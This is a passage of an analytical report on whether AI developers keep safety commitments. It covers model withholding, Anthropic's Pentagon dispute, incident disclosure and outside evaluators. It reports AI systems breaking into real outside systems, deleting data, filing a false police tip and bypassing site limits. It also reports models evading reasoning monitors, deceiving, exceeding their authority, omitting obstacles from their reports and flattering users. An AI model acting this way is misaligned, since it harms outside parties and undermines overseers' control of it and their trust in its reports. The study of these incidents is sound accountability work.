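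Companies cited competition in almost every explanation they gave. Competition alone is a poor predictor of whether a promise will be kept, since every leading developer has faced it throughout and some promises have survived. It matters because it determines how much a company would suffer by keeping a promise. A six-month pause does little harm to a company whose rivals have also stopped, but it can ruin one that is about to lose its customers. Companies also act on competition that they only expect. Anthropic withdrew its commitment because of a situation that it said had not yet happened, so outsiders have reason to doubt a promise even before a rival pulls ahead.

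Nobody could enforce these promises. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no one outside the company had to agree. Google's employees could protest the change but not prevent it. California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic published version 3.0, but it doesn't stop a developer from loosening its framework. Anthropic also says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, so a voluntary promise may never enter the text that the state can enforce.

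Some people predicted this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, had called Anthropic's policy empty from the start. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that it would one day force the company to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, where the probability was about zero by the spring of 2026. But someone who had dismissed the whole policy would also have wrongly expected Anthropic to avoid ASL-3. Considering what a company would have to give up to keep each promise gives better forecasts than trusting or dismissing its promises as a group.

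That conclusion rests on a handful of cases, most of them well known because a company withdrew something. It was also drawn after the fact, when it is easier to see how burdensome each promise was. Zhu's count, in which 43 percent of commitments were lost or loosened at the next revision, gives a broader starting point. If each revision affected commitments at random, a commitment would have about a 57 percent chance of surviving one revision intact and a 32 percent chance of surviving two. The chances should be lower for a burdensome promise that nobody enforces and higher for an easy one that the company already fulfils.

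By this reasoning, Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections is likely to last, because the company has already built them and its customers are used to them. Its promise to delay while it is clearly ahead of every rival is more doubtful. A long delay could end that lead, the company itself judges whether it has one, and it has never said publicly that the condition applied.

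## Holding back a model or refusing a contract

Shelving a finished model or turning down a contract should be better evidence than promising to pause later, because the developer gives something up immediately. But companies also hold products back for many ordinary reasons, and they can describe almost any delay as caution.

Four questions help distinguish caution from other motives. The first is how much the company expected to lose when it made the decision, which may differ greatly from what it actually lost. The second is whether a commercial or technical reason explains the decision equally well. If one does, the decision is almost no evidence of caution, however large the sacrifice. The third is how long the restraint lasted, because a product can slip by a few weeks for reasons unrelated to safety. The fourth is whether outsiders could check the reason the company gave.

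### GPT-2 and the first Claude

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but declined to release it because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. That day it published a version less than a tenth of the size, and it released larger versions in May and August. It released the full model on November 5, writing that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

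OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so waiting nearly nine months to release the full model lost it little revenue. The delay attracted a great deal of attention, and some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for that purpose. But outsiders could check its reason unusually well, because they could experiment with the smaller versions, and in August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. No visible wave of fake news followed. OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger, but its worry may still have been sincere.

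A year later OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept the model itself private. It again cited misuse, but it also said selling access would pay for its research. From then on it had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to keep its models private, so outsiders could learn little about its commitment to safety from that choice.

Anthropic won more praise for delaying the first Claude, which it had trained by spring 2022 but did not release until March 2023. CSET counted the delay as a costly signal because Anthropic had given up early revenue and stayed out of the hurried competition that followed ChatGPT. The comparison was unfavorable to OpenAI, and Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, was on OpenAI's board. Altman complained to her about it a few weeks before she and three other directors dismissed him.

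In hindsight, it is easy to exaggerate what Anthropic gave up. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew how many people would pay for a chatbot, and Anthropic was a small research company with nothing on sale. The market was obviously valuable once ChatGPT appeared on November 30, and Anthropic still waited three and a half months to release Claude. Those months are better evidence than the earlier ones, but a small company also needs time to build a product, and Anthropic was already testing Claude with selected partners. Outsiders had only the company's own account of its motives. CSET cautioned that companies may think about the cost of a signal differently from governments.

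### The belief that Anthropic would stay behind

The delay nevertheless fed a widespread belief that Anthropic would not release a model more capable than any its competitors had released. Anthropic had written in March 2023 that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and Claude and Claude 2 were both weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Moskovitz got this impression from a conversation with Amodei, and so did the writer Gwern Branwen, who recalled understanding from a talk in October 2022 that Anthropic would build leading models for research but release only its second-best ones.

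The release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 ended the belief. Some employees later said that the company had never had a policy of staying behind, and that doing so had been at most a working priority for a time. Defenders of the company pointed out that the only published evidence was one remark about a wish. Critics answered that several people had come away with the same impression from different employees over several years, and that the misunderstanding had suited the company.

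Anthropic's release of models weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 was almost no evidence of restraint, because a company that couldn't yet build anything better would have done the same. People who had already heard that Anthropic was cautious mistakenly took it as confirmation. By September 2026, OpenAI was promoting a new model by saying that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

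### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic feared that attackers would exploit such flaws before anyone could fix them. It gave access to about fifty organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their own software first, and promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wrote that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model.

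Anthropic probably gave up revenue, since many customers would have paid for its best model. But a shortage of computing power could have led to much the same decision. In a draft announcement that leaked in March, the company described the model as very expensive to run and said it wanted to make it more efficient before a general release. The restricted release also gave the company excellent publicity.

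Outsiders could check the danger better than in most such cases. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model and found that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had managed this, although nobody was defending the simulated network. Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of flaws it was still keeping secret, so that anyone could later confirm it had known about them in April. AISLE, a security company, reported that small, freely available models could recognise some of the same flaws when given the relevant code. This makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional, but much of the work of discovering a flaw is finding the relevant code among millions of lines.

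Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, so a later, wider release doesn't count against it. On September 1 it launched Claude Fable 5.1, as well as a Mythos 5.1 for hand-picked organisations only, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). After nearly five months, Anthropic was still holding one version back. That is much longer than an ordinary delay, and it fits concern about attackers better than a temporary shortage of computers, though a company might also keep a premium version for its largest customers.

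### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that a different model, Astra, which it was still developing, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish given only a goal.

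OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company could not rule this out. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, isolated its test environments, and set up monitors to read the model's written reasoning and flag risky activity for review and interruption. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

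By September 1 OpenAI had confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

According to the same account, which is the fullest record of what OpenAI held back, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It paused certain larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the attack.

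OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its public warning. The Next Web (2026) reported that the released version refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, and that business customers can't use it until an administrator switches it on. OpenAI at first limited the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later. It also monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools for customers, which takes significant computing power, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

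An if-then commitment had taken effect at the highest level, which is rare. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI had said it would halt further development of a model at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it announced new controls together with the warning and stopped only the work that did not meet them. OpenAI can therefore say it kept the promise, but someone who had expected a complete stop, even a brief one, would disagree.

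OpenAI acted before it had proof, which counts in its favour. A developer trying to avoid the expense could have kept testing and called the result uncertain. But a "Critical" rating also advertises the model as very powerful. And after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had strong reasons to secure its systems whatever it had promised, because a second break-in could have led to lawsuits and harsher laws. A company that cared only about its own survival might have done much the same.

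Most of the public evidence that the safeguards work comes from OpenAI's own tests. In one set of traps modelled on the July attack, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted forbidden systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when OpenAI told it to.

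Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected to "opaque recurrence", in which a model carries its reasoning forward in a form that people can't read. Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret in such a model. ZURB quotes him as calling it maybe "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI was careful about what the public could do with Astra, but the model was harder to monitor than its previous one.

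### A cancelled model and its replacement

Twenty-five days after that release, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026), Jain said the model improved on its predecessor in some areas but fell short on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to users.

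When OpenAI cancelled an upgrade planned for October, its customers still had a model less than a month old. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), so customers got a new model between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October the cancelled one would have appeared.

A commercial motive explains the decision nearly as well as a safety motive. Companies pay for agents like Astra to work in their files and accounts with little supervision, and few would want one that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from giving up at obstacles. Any company selling agents has to solve that problem to make a good product.

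In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, said he thought OpenAI was right to halt the rollout. He found it odd that anyone was debating this, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. By that standard, OpenAI did only the minimum that decency required. He added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

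Fazl Barez of Oxford called the decision "great news" but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules rather than talk of slowing down. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also gave OpenAI credit but argued that the decision should not be up to a private company. Sunil reports that David Krueger, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, welcomed the decision but thinks nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely. None of them had seen the test results, so they were judging the company's explanation.

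The replacement makes the episode harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as a frontier model for the hardest projects. It reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault, though the company says that extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduce the problem in the new model.

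*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Outsiders would need to see GPT-6.1's scores beside those of its replacement to tell whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 it asked its AI suppliers to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until February 27 to drop them. He threatened otherwise to cancel the contract and declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

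Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which keeps defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic adopted these limits before anyone pressed it to drop them. In June 2024, when it loosened its usage rules for some government agencies, it wrote that its restrictions on weapons would remain. Amodei said that neither disputed use had ever been part of its contracts with the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its word on a known date, when an exceptionally powerful customer was demanding the opposite.

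The contract was a small loss. Anthropic had reported annualised revenue of $14 billion that month, so even the full $200 million was about 1.4 percent of a year's sales. The designation threatened far more. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by as much as several billion dollars. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was asking the court for urgent help, but Hegseth had threatened the designation before Amodei answered, so the company knew it was risking more than one contract.

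Anthropic also gained from refusing. Within days, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Many of its employees care about these limits, and backing down in public would have angered them. These incentives make the refusal somewhat weaker evidence about the leaders' values. Yet OpenAI, which also employs people who care about these limits, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Altman said the agreement respected similar limits, and OpenAI tightened the wording on surveillance after critics called it too loose. Since another developer under similar pressure found terms it could accept, not every company in Anthropic's position would have refused.

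The government said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic feared. It argued that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that military policy required human judgement over the use of force. It objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations, which it said elected leaders and their commanders should control. Amodei replied that the law had not kept up with AI. For example, the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone.

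In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

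Outsiders can learn from the refusal without deciding who was right. Anthropic held to its terms when a customer tried to change them, and someone who thinks the Pentagon should control its own tools may consider it a bad supplier for the same reason that others trust it. The terms, the threat and the punishment are public, and the restraint has lasted more than nine months.

### From one stand to the next

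| Case | Expected loss | Other explanation | Duration | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Small | Publicity | Under nine months | Smaller versions, independent copy |
| First Claude | Unclear until ChatGPT | Product not ready | Most of a year | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wider sales | Scarce computing power | Nearly five months, then partly continued | Government tests, published fingerprints |
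| GPT-6 Astra | Weeks of sales and training | Repairs after a break-in | 27 days from warning to release | Mostly the company's own tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | One upgrade | Faulty product | 50 days to a replacement | None at the time |
| Pentagon terms | A contract and a threatened ban | Loyalty of staff and customers | Over nine months | Public threats and court cases |

Holding back a model or refusing a contract is stronger evidence that a developer will keep a later, harder promise when the loss it accepted is close to the loss the later promise would require. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every developer has a limit to the loss it will accept for safety, and that an outsider thinks a certain developer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The chance that it would accept a loss of 60 is then 40 percent. If it has already accepted a loss of 5, the outsider can rule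 out only limits below 5, and the chance rises to 42 percent. The chance would rise to 50 percent if it had accepted a loss of 20, and to 80 percent if it had accepted a loss of 50.

The release decisions mostly involved small sacrifices, like the cost of 5. A few weeks' delay, or the loss of one upgrade, is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would give up its place among the leaders. Anthropic's refusal was a larger sacrifice, but its revenue was growing fast and it could afford to lose a customer. Anthropic could lose most of its customers if it paused for a long time while rivals carried on.

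The calculation also assumes that a developer has the same limit on every issue, and Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 is a strong reason to doubt that. On February 24, it published the framework without its old pause commitment. Two days later, the same leaders kept another promise at considerable risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms, so predicting either decision from the other would have given the wrong answer.

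Cost probably explains part of the difference, but the two promises also differ in how much they depend on rivals. Anthropic argued that it would achieve little by pausing alone, because careless rivals would carry on. When it refuses to let anyone use Claude for mass surveillance, it keeps the model out of that work whatever its rivals do, although the Pentagon can still buy from them. A developer may well find it easier to keep promises about its own part in a harm than promises that make sense only if others join in.

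Restraint on one issue should therefore count as evidence of restraint on another, but as weaker evidence, much as one Texas plant's violations were only a partial guide to those at its owner's other plants. If an outsider thinks a developer's limit on one issue is equally likely to apply to a second issue or to be unrelated to it, a stand that raised the 40 percent to 50 on the first issue would raise it only to 45 on the second.

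A developer may also drop a stand it once took, as Google did with its pledge on weapons. Amodei has said that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve them. If they became reliable enough, Anthropic could lift its restriction on that use without any change in its leaders' values. Its objection to mass surveillance doesn't depend on how well the models work, so it may last longer.

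Holding back a release is also different from stopping development. Anthropic's staff and partners kept using Mythos Preview while the public could not, and OpenAI kept building Astra under tighter rules. OpenAI's interrupted training runs in July and August and Anthropic's delay in training its next model come closer to what a pause commitment requires. But OpenAI stopped after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and a developer with a pause commitment has to stop before anything goes wrong.

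## Disclosing incidents and letting outsiders check

Outsiders usually learn about a developer's failures from the developer. A developer that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds may therefore look worse than one that never searches or doesn't publish what it finds.

### Why an honest count can look bad

The number of incidents a developer reports is

reported incidents = N × d × r

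where N is the number that really happened, d is the share the developer detects, and r is the share of detected incidents that it discloses. The table shows three invented developers.

| Developer | Real incidents | Detected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 30 (75%) | 24 (80% of those detected) |
| Careless | 100 | 20 (20%) | 18 (90%) |
| Secretive | 100 | 80 (80%) | 8 (10%) |

Someone who ranks developers by how few incidents they have published would put the secretive developer first and the careful one last, although the careful one had fewer than half as many incidents as either of the others. The careless developer discloses a larger share of the incidents it finds than the careful one does, but it finds few of them.

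Trends can mislead too. Suppose the careful developer had 80 incidents the year before, detected a quarter of them, and disclosed 80 percent of those, or 16. Its published total has since risen by half even though its incidents have fallen by half.

To correct for this, outsiders need to estimate d, the detection rate, which they can do if two parties search separately. If an outside team finds 12 of the careful developer's incidents, and the developer had already logged 9 of them, its detection rate is probably about 75 percent. Its 30 logged incidents then imply about 40 in total. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones are in the next catch. If both searches tend to miss the same incidents, this method overestimates the detection rate and underestimates the total.

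In July 2026, for example, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found some that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. The first scan had caught three of the four, but four is a tiny sample and Anthropic was checking its own work.

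Anthropic also tested new monitoring tools on the first three incidents it found. One tool, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because it accepted the model's claim that its targets were simulated. A developer may therefore be least likely to detect the incidents that matter most.

### What happened to companies that reported themselves

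The best evidence on whether companies that report their own violations go on to behave better comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy. The agency can waive much of the penalty if a company discovers a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and fixes it. In return, the company commits to keep policing its own conduct.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that had reported themselves under this policy with similar facilities that had not. The self-reporters went on to comply better with the law and improve their environmental performance. Regulators meanwhile shifted enforcement away from them, which Toffel and Short concluded they had earned.

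The 2008 version of the study suggests an important limit. Toffel and Short looked at abnormal events, such as accidents, that released toxic pollution. On average, these became less common at facilities that had committed to police themselves. They found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean compliance records, but none at those with worse records.

The fall in accidents is more convincing than the improvement in compliance, because inspectors who visit less often will find fewer violations even if nothing has improved. But facilities report their own toxic releases, so the counting problem applies here too. The facilities also chose to confess, so some may already have been improving, though this matters less for predicting conduct.

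*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by the same two researchers, examines when commitments to self-policing led to real changes at industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. The Stanford Social Innovation Review summarized the advice for regulators as watching companies rather than warning them. Facilities with poor past compliance were less likely to follow through.

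This is probably because a company that reports itself to escape a threat has little reason to keep up its efforts once the threat is gone, unless it expects another inspection. In an earlier study, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them.

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* shows that a regulator saves effort when violators report themselves. To persuade them, it must make confessing no more expensive than staying silent. If a violator has a 20 percent chance of being caught and fined $100,000, silence costs it $20,000 on average, and it will confess for any smaller fine. If the chance of being caught is 1 percent, it will confess only for a fine below $1,000. A company that cares only about money has no reason to confess if it has no chance of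 being caught.

When an AI developer admits an incident, the admission should count as stronger evidence that it will keep its safety promises if its earlier record is good and if outsiders can keep monitoring it afterwards.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for information about an unsolved homicide. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

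The tip went unnoticed for 72 days, until Anthropic discovered it in its own logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days later, on October 7, and published an account on October 9, 83 days after the tip.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

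The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

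Anthropic described the real-world impact as "minimal". It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers have to take its assessment largely on trust. The Philadelphia case is an exception, because the police could look up the tip and say what happened to it.

Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports this change. Anthropic had already tightened its cybersecurity tests in August, but the task that produced the tip was not one of those. The tip is evidence that Anthropic had let a model act on live websites without promptly checking what it did there, but not that the August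 changes failed, since it came before them.

The disclosure is fairly good evidence of candour. The police would probably never have traced the tip to Anthropic, so an unreliable developer could have kept quiet at little risk. There was still some risk, because METR had recently obtained wide access to Anthropic's records for another investigation, and the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public, when hiding a known problem can be expensive. It is also easier to admit a small embarrassment than a serious failure. The 72 days are instead evidence of how well Anthropic can see what its own models are doing, and on that the case reflects badly on the company.

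### Faster and slower disclosures

The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in the summer were much more serious. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. In its July 30 announcement, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

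*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic started looking for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. Anthropic's first explanation was also too favorable to Claude. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures and said Claude seemed to have believed that its targets were simulated. On September 9 it withdrew that explanation and said it now thought Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been willing to cause harm to finish its task. It also published the full record of the incident that worried it most, so outsiders can test the new explanation.

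That correction took 41 days. It is better evidence than the original announcement that the developer will keep its safety promises, because few outsiders could have shown that the first explanation was wrong. Penalising corrections when scoring developers would encourage them to say as little as possible at first.

In another case, outside testers found the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during the institute's cybersecurity tests, affecting real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which it no longer does as standard. Anthropic published its detailed assessment 80 days later, but it deserves credit only for the analysis because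 the institute had already disclosed the incident.

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face the same month it happened. It published a follow-up on August 26, according to the list of posts on its *Security* page. It also released enough detail for Anthropic to build a simulation inspired by the attack. But the victim was another company, which could have gone public itself, so even an unreliable developer would probably have said something.

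An earlier OpenAI case is easier to judge. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and users quickly noticed. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published a long account on May 2. The company admitted that some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had released the update anyway because other results looked good. Outsiders could not have discovered this damaging detail, so disclosing it is better evidence of candour than the speed of the response.

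In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, but it didn't say who. It promised to publish the instructions, review changes to them and monitor the chatbot around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a different change to the chatbot's code. It explained both incidents promptly, but the measures it promised after the first did not prevent the second.

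| Incident | Who found it | Time to a public account | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's false police tip | Anthropic | 83 days | Cut live internet access in internal evaluations |
| Claude's January break-in | Anthropic | More than seven months | Searched far more records |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users | One week for the full account | Made such behaviour grounds to block a launch |
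| Grok's claims about South Africa | Users | One day | Published instructions and added review |

The fastest accounts were of failures the public had already seen. A company can't hide such a failure, and if it says nothing, others will explain it instead. Speed is more informative when only the company knows about the failure, and it should then be measured from discovery to disclosure.

By that measure, one of OpenAI's older incidents counts against it. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. For more than a year, a count based on OpenAI's published incidents would have left this one out.

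### What reporting deadlines change

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. These deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so neither law's would have covered the 72 days before Anthropic noticed the false tip. Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police, which would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's.

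Probably neither law would have applied to the tip. California's definition broadly covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. Even the break-ins may fall outside it, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. A developer can therefore still legally keep secret many of the incidents from which outsiders could learn the most about it.

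A compulsory report is weaker evidence of a developer's character than a voluntary one. Suppose, for illustration, that a reliable developer would have an 80 percent chance of voluntarily disclosing a certain incident, and an unreliable one a 30 percent chance. An outsider who initially thought the developer equally likely to be either would be 73 percent confident that it was reliable after it disclosed the incident. If the law raised those chances to 98 and 90 percent, the outsider would be only 52 percent confident after the same disclosure.

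An omission is then stronger evidence against a developer. An unreliable developer is now five times as likely as a reliable one to have left the incident out, so discovering the omission would lower the outsider's confidence that the developer is reliable from 50 percent to 17. The law also makes omissions easier to identify. If a former employee or a victim describes a reportable incident, the state can check whether the company filed a report. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that stays silent has broken no rule and can say it thought the incident too minor to mention.

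The public can't easily make that comparison. California exempts these reports from its public records law and, starting in 2027, will publish only anonymous summaries. The state may come to know fairly well which developers report promptly, but investors, customers and researchers would still depend on what companies choose to publish.

The deadlines also give developers a reason not to search their records, because the clock starts only when a developer learns of an incident. The fines don't do much to correct this. If the state had a 5 percent chance of discovering a hidden incident and could fine the company $1 million, staying silent would cost the company $50,000 on average, far less than it might lose in sales from bad publicity. The best remedy is to have outsiders look for incidents too.

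### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests whether models deceive their developers, so it has an interest in getting more access, but the argument is sound. A model can do damage inside a company long before customers use it, and testing the final version won't show whether the company's monitors were working during development.

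Some companies had already let outsiders see more than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report. Because all four took part, participation doesn't help distinguish them from one another.

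In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR had already received broad access to investigate the summer's break-ins. Anthropic agreed to let METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both parties consented, although Anthropic said it intended to give METR all the time it needed.

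Sam Altman promised similar "employee-like" access at OpenAI on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, and thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

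| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, similar to employees | Can require narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, on four agreed questions | Can request redactions of confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, selected models and tests | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
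| METR at OpenAI | One large training run, with METR setting priorities | Can redact confidential material and request a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Can redact confidential material and request a delay |

Delaying a report can be reasonable, since a company may need to repair a weakness before attackers read about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for time to fix findings before publication in the principles for assessors it published in September. But a company could also use the delay to release a model before the report appears. Outsiders should therefore check whether the agreement limits the delay, and compare the date of any unfavourable report with the dates of releases.

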